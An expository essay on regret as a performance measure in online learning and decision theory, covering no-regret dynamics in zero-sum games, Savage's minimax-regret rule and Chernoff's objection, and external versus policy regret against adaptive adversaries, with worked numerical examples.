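In a zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other wins. Suppose Ann and Ben play such a game for $T$ rounds, and $G(x, y)$ is Ann's expected loss when she chooses her move with probabilities $x$ and Ben chooses his with probabilities $y$. Each uses a no-regret algorithm, with regret per round of at most $\varepsilon_A$ for Ann and $\varepsilon_B$ for Ben. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the averages of the probabilities they used over the $T$ rounds, and let $g$ be Ann's average loss per round.

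Ann did almost as well as her best fixed response to Ben's play, and Ben did almost as well as his best fixed response to hers:

$$g \le \min_x G(x, \bar{y}) + \varepsilon_A, \qquad g \ge \max_y G(\bar{x}, y) - \varepsilon_B.$$

Combining the two inequalities gives

$$\max_y G(\bar{x}, y) - \min_x G(x, \bar{y}) \;\le\; \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B.$$

If Ann plays $\bar{x}$ and Ben plays $\bar{y}$, neither can gain more than $\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B$ per round by switching, so the pair is an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a game with three moves for each player and payoffs between $-1$ and 1, Hedge reduces the possible gain to about 0.03 after 10,000 rounds.

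The argument does not establish how the players behave in any particular round. In one of Orabona's examples, one player chooses $x$ to make $(x-5)(y-5)$ small while the other chooses $y$ to make it large, and both use gradient descent. Their average choices converge to the equilibrium, where both choose 5, but their choices in individual rounds do not converge to it.

Orabona also uses the argument in reverse to prove a version of the minimax theorem. Since no-regret algorithms exist, the gap between the two sides can be made as small as one likes. The value of such a game is therefore the same whether a player commits to a strategy before or after the opponent.

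Poker has far too many strategies for plain Hedge. A strategy has to specify what to do in every situation a player might face, so 30 situations with two options each give over a billion strategies. That many strategies would barely raise the regret bound, since the logarithm of a billion is about 21, but Hedge would need a billion weights. Counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, instead tracks a form of regret separately for each situation. Recht's *Arbitrary Geometry*, which the Theory of Computing Report carried on 3 April 2026, describes the convergence result as the backbone of modern poker programs. A program can play against itself many times and then use its average strategy in real games.

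### A guaranteed minimum against any opponent

Ann may also face an opponent who isn't using a learning algorithm, or who doesn't care about winning. Her *maximin value*, $v$, is the highest average winnings per round that she can guarantee by choosing moves with fixed probabilities, even if the opponent knows them.

Take the probabilities that secure $v$. Against the moves the opponent actually made, they would have won Ann at least $vT$ on average. Their total is a weighted average of the totals of her fixed actions, so at least one fixed action would also have won at least $vT$. If her regret is $R_T$, she therefore wins at least

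$$vT - R_T$$

in expectation. With sublinear regret, her average winnings fall below $v$ by an amount that shrinks to zero.

This also covers adaptive opponents, who can respond to everything Ann did in earlier rounds, because the argument uses only the moves actually played. The argument requires that each round's payoff depend only on that round's moves, and that the opponent move without seeing Ann's current random draw. Ann doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs, or even the rules of the game, as long as she sees what each of her actions would have won.

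In matching pennies with a stake of 1, the maximin value is 0, and a player can secure it in expectation by tossing a coin every round. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge might do slightly worse, with an expected loss of at most 118. But if the opponent shows heads 6,000 times, always playing heads would have won the matching player 2,000, so Hedge's expected winnings are at least 1,882, while the coin-tosser's are still 0.

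In games that aren't zero-sum, the maximin value can be far below what a player could have obtained, and the guarantee doesn't prevent the opponent from exploiting the learner.

### Does this defend regret as a measure?

In *Arbitrary Geometry*, Recht doubts that regret is useful on its own, but he values regret bounds for consequences like these. He adds that the bounds are often easy to prove, and he likes what they reveal about machine learning. A regret bound holds for any sequence of data, and averaging is enough to turn it into a guarantee about new examples. He therefore concludes that most such guarantees come from geometry, not from anything mysterious about learning.

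This is a good reason to prove regret bounds, but a much weaker reason to rank learners by their regret, because low regret is sufficient for these results but not necessary. Suppose one of ten experts has an average loss of 0.3 on random data and the other nine have an average loss of 0.5. A crude learner could follow experts at random for 5,000 rounds while tracking all their losses, then stick with the best one for another 5,000. Its regret would be about 900, far above Hedge's bound of 107, yet it would almost certainly end up with the right expert. That would satisfy an engineer who only wanted a rule for future use. Similarly, the coin-tosser in matching pennies secures the full maximin value despite a regret of 2,000 against the opponent who favours heads.

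One can reply that the crude learner relies on the data being random. An adversary could make one expert look best for the first half and then have it fail in every round of the second, and Hedge's guarantee would still hold. That is an advantage for someone who doesn't know what the source of the data will do. But Hedge guarantees only a small gap to the best fixed action, which matters only to someone who already accepts that benchmark. The maximin guarantee comes closest to an independent defence, since it concerns what the learner wins against any opponent, without using a benchmark.

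Regret is easiest to justify without theorems when the losses during learning are what matter. If the ten experts are treatments and each round is a patient, the crude learner's regret of 900 is harm that patients suffered while the learner gathered information, and a good final choice doesn't undo it. Recht exempts this kind of medical trial from his complaint.

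## Is minimising regret a rational rule of choice?

Statisticians used regret to make single decisions before anyone used it to judge learners. They were studying choice under ignorance, where someone must pick an option knowing how good each option would be in each possible state of the world, but without probabilities for the states. One answer is to pick the option with the smallest worst-case regret. By 1954 this rule faced a serious objection, which also applies to learners.

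### Wald's rule and Savage's alternative

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst loss is smallest, as if playing a game against Nature. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, quotes Wald's modest defence of this rule. Wald accepted that Nature does not intend harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it does, since nobody knows what it will do.

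In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Leonard Savage redefined loss as regret. An option's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. Savage's rule, now called *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, explains the change with the example of a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it isn't. Buying a new ladder never loses more than 1, while any plan that sometimes uses the old one has a higher expected loss if that ladder is defective. Under Wald's rule, the owner therefore buys a new ladder, even if a free and very accurate test has just found the old one sound.

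Under minimax regret, the test result can affect the choice. Suppose the test is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the old ladder is defective, relying on the test has an expected regret of 0.45, from a 5 per cent chance of being 9 units worse off. If the ladder is sound, the expected regret is 0.1. Buying a new ladder whatever the test shows has a regret of 2 if the old one was sound, so relying on the test has the lower maximum regret.

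Planners have a similar complaint about Wald's rule. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) considers a disaster scenario in which every option is very expensive. Wald's rule picks whichever option is slightly cheaper in the disaster, even if another would save far more in all the other scenarios. Regret subtracts the part of the cost that no decision could have avoided.

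The case for regret in online learning has the same shape, and one of Savage's examples comes very close to it. A forecaster watches $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability $p$, then announces a probability $q$ of heads on the next toss and pays the squared error. The expected loss is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Announcing 1/2 whatever the tosses were guarantees an expected loss of 1/4, and every other method has a higher worst-case loss. Wald's rule therefore selects a forecast that does not depend on the data, and it favours the coin-tosser in the bit-guessing game for the same reason. The first term is the loss that even someone who knew $p$ would incur, and subtracting it leaves the regret. The minimax-regret forecast does use the data. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, it is about 0.86. Its expected regret is about 0.002 for every $p$, while always announcing 1/2 can have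 a regret of 0.25.

The two arguments use different benchmarks. Savage measures regret against the payoff of the best available option. In the bit-guessing game the options are algorithms, and for every sequence some algorithm happens to guess every bit correctly. Savage's benchmark would therefore be zero mistakes on every sequence, so regret would equal total loss and his rule would become Wald's. Since no learner can match that benchmark, learning theorists use a shorter list of experts, which they have to choose separately from the available algorithms.

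### An option that nobody picks

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that, under minimax regret, adding an option that is not itself chosen can reverse the choice between two others. The table below gives the payoffs of three options in two states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Worst regret, A and B only | Worst regret, A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
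| C | 10 | −10 | | 15 |

With only A and B available, A's worst regret is 5, in state 2, and B's is 4, in state 1, so minimax regret picks B. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 1 from 6 to 10. B's worst regret rises to 8 while A's stays at 5, so the rule switches to A, even though it doesn't pick C and the payoffs of A and B haven't changed. Wald's rule picks B both times, because its ranking of each option depends only on that option's worst payoff.

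Randomising weakens the reversal but doesn't remove it. If the chooser may draw an option at random, minimax regret gives A a probability of 4/9 when only A and B are available, and 8/9 once C is added, even though C gets a probability of zero.

Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones. Savage compares this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. Savage agrees that this would be absurd in a rule meant to find the best option, but replies that nobody claims minimax regret does that. It is a rule of thumb for people whose probabilities are too vague to use. It can also serve as a compromise in a group whose members disagree, and a new option might reasonably change which of the existing options the group settles on.

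Savage admits that the rule can give silly advice even without a third option. In the 1950s, someone following it would have tossed a coin to decide whether to accept an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Savage finds the rule most acceptable when the most regret it can lead to is small compared with the possible losses from other serious options, which is often the case when observations are cheap. Giocoli reports that by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

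The reversal is also easy to produce on purpose. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. A firm bidding for a contract could therefore help its project by getting such an option added to the list. This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to decide which parts of its network to reinforce.

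Minimising the largest regret can produce a cycle when options are compared in pairs. Suppose a bridge has delays of 0, 1 and 3 in three kinds of weather, a tunnel has 1, 3 and 0, and a ferry has 3, 0 and 1. Between any two routes, the rule picks the one with the largest advantage in any single kind of weather. It therefore picks the tunnel over the bridge, the ferry over the tunnel, and the bridge over the ferry.

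### Which axioms the rule keeps

One can also judge a rule by listing the properties a sensible rule should have and checking which it satisfies. Milnor (1951) compared several rules this way in *Games Against Nature*. Jörg Stoye later identified what a chooser gains and loses by replacing Wald's rule with minimax regret.

Minimax regret gains a property called *independence*. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether you get the option you chose or a fixed prize that doesn't depend on your choice. The prize shouldn't affect which option you choose, because your choice matters only if you don't get the prize. Wald's rule fails this test. It selects B over A without the prize, but if the prize pays 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, the averages are (3, 5) for A and (1, 7.5) for B, and the rule selects A. Under minimax regret the prize cancels out. The worst regrets are halved, to 2.5 for A and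 2 for B, so the rule still selects B.

Minimax regret violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, as the effect of adding C shows. According to Anderson and Zachary, Stoye gives eight axioms that together imply minimax regret, and two of them are weaker versions of this property. Under one of these, a new option can't affect the choice among the others if, in every state, some existing option already pays at least as much. C can affect the choice because it pays 10 in state 1; if it paid 6 or less there, it would change nothing.

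It is hard to recover the full property while still choosing by regret. Anderson and Zachary show that if a rule depends continuously on regrets, never rewards extra regret and ignores irrelevant options, it must be equivalent to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats such reversals as the observable sign that a chooser is unsure of the probabilities. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) applies the rule repeatedly, but this version has all eight of the properties Nordbrock wanted only in some decision problems.

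Each rule has a drawback. Wald's rule can ignore overwhelming evidence, minimising expected cost requires probabilities, and minimax regret depends on options that nobody wants. Someone who truly has no probabilities may reasonably accept the last drawback, but they can call the chosen option the best only relative to the list of options considered.

### When the benchmark matters for learners

On a single fixed sequence of losses, the benchmark makes no difference to how two learners compare. Regret subtracts the same number from both totals, so

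$$R_T(\text{first}) - R_T(\text{second}) = L_{\text{first}} - L_{\text{second}}.$$

On the eight mornings with the bridge and the tunnel, the driver's regret was 0.8, Hedge's 0.28 and the coin-tosser's 0.1. Measured against the bridge instead of the tunnel, each figure would be 0.2 lower, with the order and the gaps unchanged. (This holds only if both learners face the same losses, which an adaptive adversary need not provide.)

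The benchmark also cancels if one averages regret over sequences with known probabilities. Lim and Park (2026) make this point about statistical decisions in general in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. With a single set of probabilities, the option with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected payoff. An engineer willing to put probabilities on sequences can therefore rank learners by expected loss without calculating regret.

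The benchmark matters once the engineer takes the worst case over sequences, because it varies between sequences and so affects which one is worst. The three-round game of guessing bits shows this with two learners. The first, the repeater, comes from Rakhlin's construction for the two experts "always 0" and "always 1", and it leans towards repeating earlier bits. The second tosses a fair coin every round. We then add a third expert, which guesses 0 in the first round and the opposite of the previous bit in each later round.

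| Bits | Expected mistakes (repeater / coin) | Regret with two experts | Regret with three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 111 | 0.75 / 1.5 | 0.75 / 1.5 | 0.75 / 1.5 |
| 010 | 1.75 / 1.5 | 0.75 / 0.5 | 1.75 / 1.5 |
| the other five | 1.75 / 1.5 | 0.75 / 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.5 |
| **Worst case** | **1.75 / 1.5** | **0.75 / 1.5** | **1.75 / 1.5** |

The repeater has the smaller worst-case regret with two experts, but the coin-tosser does when a third is added. Both learners ignore the new expert and predict as before. The ranking changes because the new expert predicts 010 perfectly, which lowers the benchmark on that sequence from one mistake to none.

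This is Chernoff's reversal, though it seems less absurd here than at the butcher's. There, the chooser could have picked option C but didn't want it. Here, each expert on the list represents a pattern that the engineer would like the learner to catch, and someone who starts to care about alternating bits has a reason to think less of a learner that favours the opposite pattern. But this makes worst-case regret a measure of how well a learner suits a given list, so which of the two learners is better at learning depends on the list.

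Taking the worst case has another drawback, unrelated to the list. In Savage's coin example, the obvious forecast is the observed share of heads. With 100,000 tosses, the minimax-regret forecast has a worst-case regret about 0.6 per cent smaller than the obvious forecast's, but its regret is about 55 per cent larger if the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Savage thinks most people would choose the obvious forecast and accepts this as a valid objection. Similarly, a ranking by worst-case regret can depend on a tiny difference on one sequence, regardless of large differences on all the others.

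### Does a bound against every expert solve the problem?

A defender of regret can reply that learning theorists seldom need to pick one list. The proof of Hedge's bound works for any expert, so the same allowance holds against every expert on the list, not only the best. If someone later decides that half the experts were irrelevant, the guarantee against the rest still holds. An engineer who can't decide between a short list and a longer one that includes it can run Hedge on the longer list and get a guarantee for both. The allowance is often only slightly larger than it would be for the short list, since it depends only on the logarithm of the number of experts.

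The reply also works in the three-round game. On coin-toss bits every learner makes 1.5 mistakes on average, and the best of the three experts makes 0.625. Rakhlin's construction therefore gives a new learner whose regret against all three experts is 0.875 on every sequence. Its regret against the original two experts is also at most 0.875, which is 0.125 more than the repeater's 0.75, but the engineer no longer has to choose between the two lists.

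This is a good answer for someone who wants a guarantee. It also meets Savage's condition for using the rule, because Hedge's allowance of 107 mistakes in 10,000 rounds with 10 experts is small compared with the number of mistakes a badly chosen expert could make. It is a weaker answer for someone who wants to rank learners. The engineer in the three-round game can't use the bounds to decide whether protection against the sequence 010 is worth 0.125 of a mistake. The guarantee also covers only the experts on the longest list, which someone has to draw up.

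Hedge doesn't have to treat all its experts alike, either. If expert $a$ starts with a share $\pi(a)$ of the total weight, the same proof gives an allowance against that expert of

$$\frac{\ln(1/\pi(a))}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and the same learning rate as before, equal starting weights give a regret bound of 107 against every expert. Giving one expert half the weight and dividing the rest equally lowers the bound against that expert to about 70 and raises it to about 121 against each of the others. Both sets of bounds hold against all ten experts at once, but the engineer has to set the weights before seeing any data, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

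## What does regret mean when the adversary reacts to the learner?

Hedge's bound holds against every expert on the list, but it measures each expert by the losses that arose while the learner was playing. This is harmless for a rain forecast, because the same rain would have fallen whatever anyone predicted. It matters a lot for a buyer who haggles with one supplier all year. If the buyer had held out in January, the supplier would have made different offers in February, so the actual offers are a poor guide to what a tougher buyer would have paid. Arora and colleagues based their 2012 case against regret on this problem.

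### Two benchmarks for one game

They write $X_t$ for the learner's action in round $t$, with a capital because the learner may randomise. As before, $f_t$ gives the loss from the whole history of actions. The learner's competitors are action sequences $y = (y_1,\dots,y_T)$ from a set $\mathcal{C}_T$, which in the simplest case contains only the sequences that repeat one action. External regret is then

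$$\max_{y\in\mathcal{C}_T}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y_t)\Big],$$

and policy regret is

$$\max_{y\in\mathcal{C}_T}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(y_1,\dots,y_t)\Big].$$

Both formulas use the same loss for the learner, but they evaluate the competitor's action $y_t$ after different histories. External regret uses the learner's real earlier actions as the history, while policy regret uses the competitor's own earlier actions.

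Arora and colleagues interpret the external benchmark as the loss of a player who secretly plays $y_1,\dots,y_T$ while the adversary keeps reacting to $X_1,\dots,X_T$. Nobody can do this, and they see no reason to compare a learner with such a player. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024), which applies policy regret to games whose state changes from move to move, calls the external benchmark "hardly interpretable" when the adversary adapts. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, who use external regret throughout their survey, concede that its interpretation is ambiguous in this case.

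The gap between the two measures can be large even when the adversary remembers only one day. Suppose an investor chooses between two stocks that each lose 0.2 every day, and pays a commission of 0.5 to switch. The investor holds stock A on the first day and switches on each of the next 99 days, for a total loss of 69.5. Holding either stock throughout would have lost 20, so the policy regret is 49.5, which is the amount spent on commissions. The external benchmark for stock A changes each day's choice to A but keeps the investor's actual choice from the day before. It therefore includes a commission on each of the 49 days that follow a day holding B, which brings the benchmark to 44.5 and the external regret to only 25.

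### Making the competitors look bad

A learner can lower its external regret by losing less or by raising the losses that the formula assigns to its competitors. Arora and colleagues imagine an action that the adversary always answers by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that finds this action and keeps repeating it loses 1 in almost every round, but its regret stops growing because the formula assigns the same losses to all its competitors. They write that such a learner is merely "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

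Suppose action A has that effect, action B doesn't, and there are no other losses. Over 1,000 rounds, always playing A gives a total loss of 999, and always playing B gives a total loss of 0. Both strategies have zero external regret, because the two actions have the same loss within any single round, but their policy regrets are 999 and 0 respectively.

An ordinary algorithm can produce the worse result, even though no designer would aim for it. A and B have equal losses in every round, so Hedge never changes their weights. It plays A half the time, has an expected loss of about 500, and would keep losing at that rate indefinitely with zero external regret.

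In this example, always playing B does well on both measures. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the measures can also be incompatible, so that any play that does well on one does badly on the other. In the paper's example, the reward in each round depends on the player's current action and the previous two. If the previous two differ, the player earns nothing. If they match, the player earns 0.5 for repeating that action and more, say 0.9, for switching.

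Sticking to one action earns 0.5 per round, and no strategy does better in the long run, since a departure brings 0.9 and then 0 where two rounds of staying would have brought 1. But in every round the other action would have paid 0.9, so the steady player's external regret grows by 0.4 per round. Anyone who earns close to 0.5 must switch rarely, and therefore has large external regret too. (The paper sets the payoff for a departure at 1, which doesn't quite work. A player who takes each action twice in turn would then earn 1 and 0 alternately, which equals the steady player's average, and would have negative external regret.)

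### A prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

These examples are artificial, but the same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known game in the social sciences. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the opponent does, a player gets more in that round by defecting.

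The learner now plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in round 1 and then always copies the learner's previous move. Since the numbers are winnings, regret is the benchmark's total minus the learner's.

If the learner always defects, it wins 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 104 in total. External regret compares this total with what the best fixed action would have won against the same opponent moves, one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Always cooperating would have won 3 against those moves, so always defecting is the best fixed action and the external regret is zero. But if the learner had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have cooperated too and the learner would have won 300, so the policy regret is 196.

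If the learner always cooperates, the opponent cooperates 100 times and the learner wins 300. The external regret is 200, because defecting against those same moves would have won 500, but the policy regret is zero.

| Learner's play | Winnings | External benchmark | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
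| Cooperate 99 times, then defect | 302 | 500 | 198 | −2 |

External regret and policy regret rank always defecting and always cooperating in opposite orders, and policy regret ranks all three strategies in the same order as their winnings. The strategy in the last row wins the most that anyone can against tit-for-tat in 100 rounds, yet its external regret is almost as high as that of unconditional cooperation. No strategy can reach the benchmark of 500, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

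A longer game doesn't help. In each round where the learner cooperates, defecting would have won it 2 more if the opponent cooperated and 1 more if the opponent defected. The external regret is therefore at least the number of rounds in which the learner cooperated, so a no-regret learner has to stop cooperating almost entirely. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound for two actions, scaled to payoffs between 0 and 5, is about 294. Hedge therefore cooperates at most about 294 times on average, and its expected total against tit-for-tat is at most about 10,900, compared with 30,000 for cooperating throughout.

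A learner can't work out its policy regret from the history of play alone, a drawback the table doesn't show. Suppose the opponent had cooperated whatever the learner did. A learner that always cooperates would see the same 100 moves and win the same 300, so it couldn't tell the two opponents apart. But always defecting would have won 500 against this one, so its policy regret would be 200 instead of zero. With full information, a learner can work out its external regret from what it has seen, but for policy regret it also has to know how the opponent would have reacted to moves the learner never made.

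### Who noticed the problem earlier

Arora and colleagues credit two groups with earlier work on the problem. Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (2002), in *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory*, studied losses that depend on earlier actions as well as the current one, with long-term effects and switching costs in mind. They calculate each expert's loss from its own past actions, so their measure is policy regret, though they don't call it that. They also give a full-information learner that does about as well as the best expert in the long run if the memory is bounded.

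Merhav and colleagues also found that memory changes which experts are worth including. They consider finite-state strategies, which record the past in a limited number of internal states. Some familiar properties of these strategies fail once losses have memory, and the natural benchmark class is then the finite-state strategies that randomise. Arora and colleagues say, however, that the 2002 paper isn't explicit about what is wrong with the standard definition of regret.

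Pucci de Farias and Megiddo (2003) point out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that minimising regret means doing as well as every expert on each fixed sequence of opponent's moves, which ignores the possibility that different experts would lead the opponent to make different moves. They conclude that the criterion makes sense only if the opponent's choices don't depend on the learner's. They too use the prisoner's dilemma, and remark that a learner that had settled on defecting would regret it very much if told that the opponent had been playing tit-for-tat.

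They propose an algorithm that gives each expert a longer and longer trial. It runs in phases, and phase $i$ goes like this:

1. With probability $1/i$, the algorithm picks an expert at random. Otherwise it picks the expert with the highest average reward so far.
2. It follows that expert for as many rounds as the number of phases the expert has now had, so the expert's first phase lasts one round and its tenth lasts ten.
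3. It updates the expert's average, using only the rewards that it actually received while following that expert.

The trials have to get longer because short ones are misleading. For example, a learner playing against tit-for-tat might alternate between two experts, one that always defects and one that always cooperates. After a phase of cooperating, $n$ rounds of defecting give an average payoff of $1 + 4/n$ per round, while $n$ rounds of cooperating after a phase of defecting give $3 - 3/n$. With one-round phases, defecting appears to be worth 5 and cooperating 0. With ten-round phases, the averages are 1.4 and 2.7, which correctly show that cooperating is better.

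In the long run, this algorithm wins at least as much per round as any expert won during the phases when the algorithm followed it, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is limited because an expert may have done badly only because of what other experts did before its turn. To show that the learner does as well as the best expert would have done alone, Pucci de Farias and Megiddo assume that the opponent is *flexible*, meaning that following an expert for long enough yields about the same average reward regardless of what happened earlier. A supplier who never forgives a weak January is not flexible, but tit-for-tat is flexible towards the two experts above because its move depends only on the previous round.

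The same two researchers published a sequel in 2006. Arora and colleagues find its results hard to compare with their own, because the sequel replaces regret with a different measure of the learner's performance. They keep the familiar form of regret, the learner's loss minus a competitor's, and change only the history that the competitor faces.

### What can be said for external regret

The objection doesn't apply to oblivious adversaries. If $f_t$ depends only on the current action, earlier actions don't affect the loss, and the two formulas give the same number. This covers weather forecasting, compressing an existing file, and any other problem where the learner cannot influence the source of its losses. The sections above mostly used examples of this kind, and their arguments for and against regret also apply to policy regret.

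External and policy regret are also close when the learner has little influence on the losses. Suppose that replacing the learner's entire past with a different one would change the loss of any action, in any round, by at most $\delta$. Each fixed action's total loss then changes by at most $\delta T$ between the two benchmarks, so the two regrets differ by at most $\delta T$. Over 10,000 rounds, this limit is 10 if $\delta$ is 0.001, which is small next to Hedge's regret bound of 107 with ten experts. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the limit is 500, and a bound on external regret alone guarantees little about policy regret. Slivkins similarly says that comparing a learner with the action that did best on the observed losses isn't always satisfactory, but is meaningful when the learner's choices don't substantially affect that action's total.

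Economists have a standard setting in which this holds. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, describe a large population whose members meet in random, anonymous pairs each round. A player is unlikely to meet the same partner again for a long time, or even to meet someone who has dealt with that partner in the meantime. It is then not worth giving up anything now to influence how a partner will behave later. In a huge population of tit-for-tat players, a defector's victim takes revenge on somebody else, and the defector goes on collecting 5 from nearly every new partner. External regret gives this player the right advice. (If everyone takes the advice, they all end up with 1.)

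It is less clear how many current applications are like this. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gives the examples of a self-driving car among drivers who adapt to it, a trading program whose patterns other traders learn to recognise, and a security system whose attackers probe its defences. A small trader may have little influence, but people attacking a security system deliberately react to what it does.

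Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that a real opponent usually pursues its own interests rather than trying to increase the learner's regret. If both players use no-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that the last $m$ moves hardly affect what they do next, then neither player has much policy regret. Hedge and EXP3, its counterpart for bandit feedback, are both stable. Tit-for-tat is not, because the opponent's last move completely determines its next action.

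This result is narrower than it sounds, because that paper's definition of policy regret replaces only the learner's last $m$ actions when the opponent has a long memory. An opponent that runs Hedge barely responds to ten unusual moves, but thousands could change its behaviour entirely, and the definition doesn't account for that. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that the assumption limits how far opponents can adapt and that the benchmark contains only constant actions. Their measure, *repeated policy regret*, compares the learner with strategies that can respond to the history of play, as tit-for-tat does.

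Low external regret still guarantees roughly the maximin value against an adaptive opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma that value is 1 per round, and the learner that always defected won slightly more than 100. This guarantee is useful to a player who knows nothing about the opponent. Always cooperating has zero policy regret against tit-for-tat, but it wins nothing against an opponent who always defects. Policy regret can also favor cautious play, depending on the opponent. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* considers an opponent that always gives the most damaging reply to the learner's current strategy. Against that opponent, the best strategy in the benchmark is the maximin strategy.

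Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi defend external regret using game theory. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy if the others don't react, and external regret is defined under the same assumption. The secret deviation that Arora and colleagues find peculiar is therefore part of the standard notion of equilibrium. Someone who runs two learners against each other to compute an equilibrium has a good reason to use external regret, whether or not it describes anything a player could do.

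But this supports external regret only for the equilibria of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only single-round equilibrium is for both players to defect, and two learners with low external regret end up there. Liu and colleagues point out that if the game repeats without end, two players using tit-for-tat are also in equilibrium. On their scale, each earns 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 when both defect, yet each player's external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

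## Can a learner keep its policy regret small?

Policy regret includes the effect of the adversary's reactions to the learner's moves, so whether any learner can guarantee small policy regret depends on how long after a move the adversary can still penalize the learner for it.

### An adversary that never forgives

Arora and colleagues prove in their 2012 paper that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. The proof uses only the learner's first move:

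1. The adversary knows the algorithm, so it can find an action $y$ that the learner takes in round 1 with some probability $p > 0$.
2. In round 1, every action loses 0.
3. From round 2 on, every action loses 1 if the learner started with $y$, and 0 if it didn't.

The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$. Playing any other action in every round would have given zero loss, so the policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$, which grows linearly with $T$. The external regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in each round.

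Randomising the first move doesn't help much. With $K$ actions, the adversary can penalise every first action except the one the learner is least likely to choose, which has probability at most $1/K$. The policy regret is then at least $(1 - 1/K)(T-1)$, or about 8,999 after 10,000 rounds with ten actions. The learner gets no warning before its first move and can't reduce the regret afterwards.

A learner can also do badly without making any single disastrous move. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that copies the calculations of EXP3, the bandit version of Hedge, and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. If the learner is running EXP3, the actions it is most likely to choose have the highest losses, so its probabilities drift towards equality. With two actions, chosen with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, its expected loss in a round is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.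 This is never below 1/2, so its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000. If the learner had always played action 1 instead, the adversary's copy of EXP3 would have given that action less and less probability, and the losses would have shrunk towards zero. At the learning rate used for EXP3's usual bound, they would have added up to about 84.

Similar results hold in repeated games, where the losses come from another player's moves. Liu and colleagues credit Schlag and Zapechelnyuk with showing in 2012 that a player can't guarantee low regret if opponents respond to its play and it can't observe their full strategies. (This has to mean a regret that counts the responses, since Hedge keeps external regret low against any opponent.)

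Liu and colleagues give their own example, based on the prisoner's dilemma. The learner gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The opponent has two extra moves, which it uses only in round 1 and which earn the learner nothing. In round 2, the opponent copies the learner's first move if it opened with one of these moves, and does the opposite if it opened with the other. From round 3 on, it repeats its round 2 move.

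The opponent knows how likely the learner is to cooperate at the start, so it can pick the opening that gives it at least a 1/2 chance of defecting for ever. The learner then averages at most 2.5 per round, based on equal chances of 4 and 1. But for either opening, one of the learner's two constant strategies would have led the opponent to cooperate for ever and earned the learner at least 3 per round. The learner therefore falls behind by an average of at least 0.5 per round, however long the game lasts.

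This opponent never looks back more than one round, yet it keeps defecting because each defection leads it to defect again in the next. A short memory therefore protects the learner only if it limits how long the learner's own actions can affect the opponent's moves, as the definition of a memory-bounded adversary requires.

### Playing in blocks

Against a memory-bounded adversary, the effects of a move wear off after $m$ rounds. Arora and colleagues use this to turn an ordinary algorithm into one with low policy regret. They divide the game into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$, and treat each block as one round:

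1. The ordinary algorithm picks an action.
2. The learner plays that action for the whole block.
3. The ordinary algorithm receives the average loss over the block, as if it were the loss of a single round.

Suppose the ordinary algorithm's external regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$. It makes $T/\tau$ decisions, each counting for $\tau$ rounds, so its external regret over all $T$ rounds is at most $\tau R(T/\tau)$. The benchmark for this regret swaps in an action $y$ for a whole block but keeps the learner's real actions before that block.

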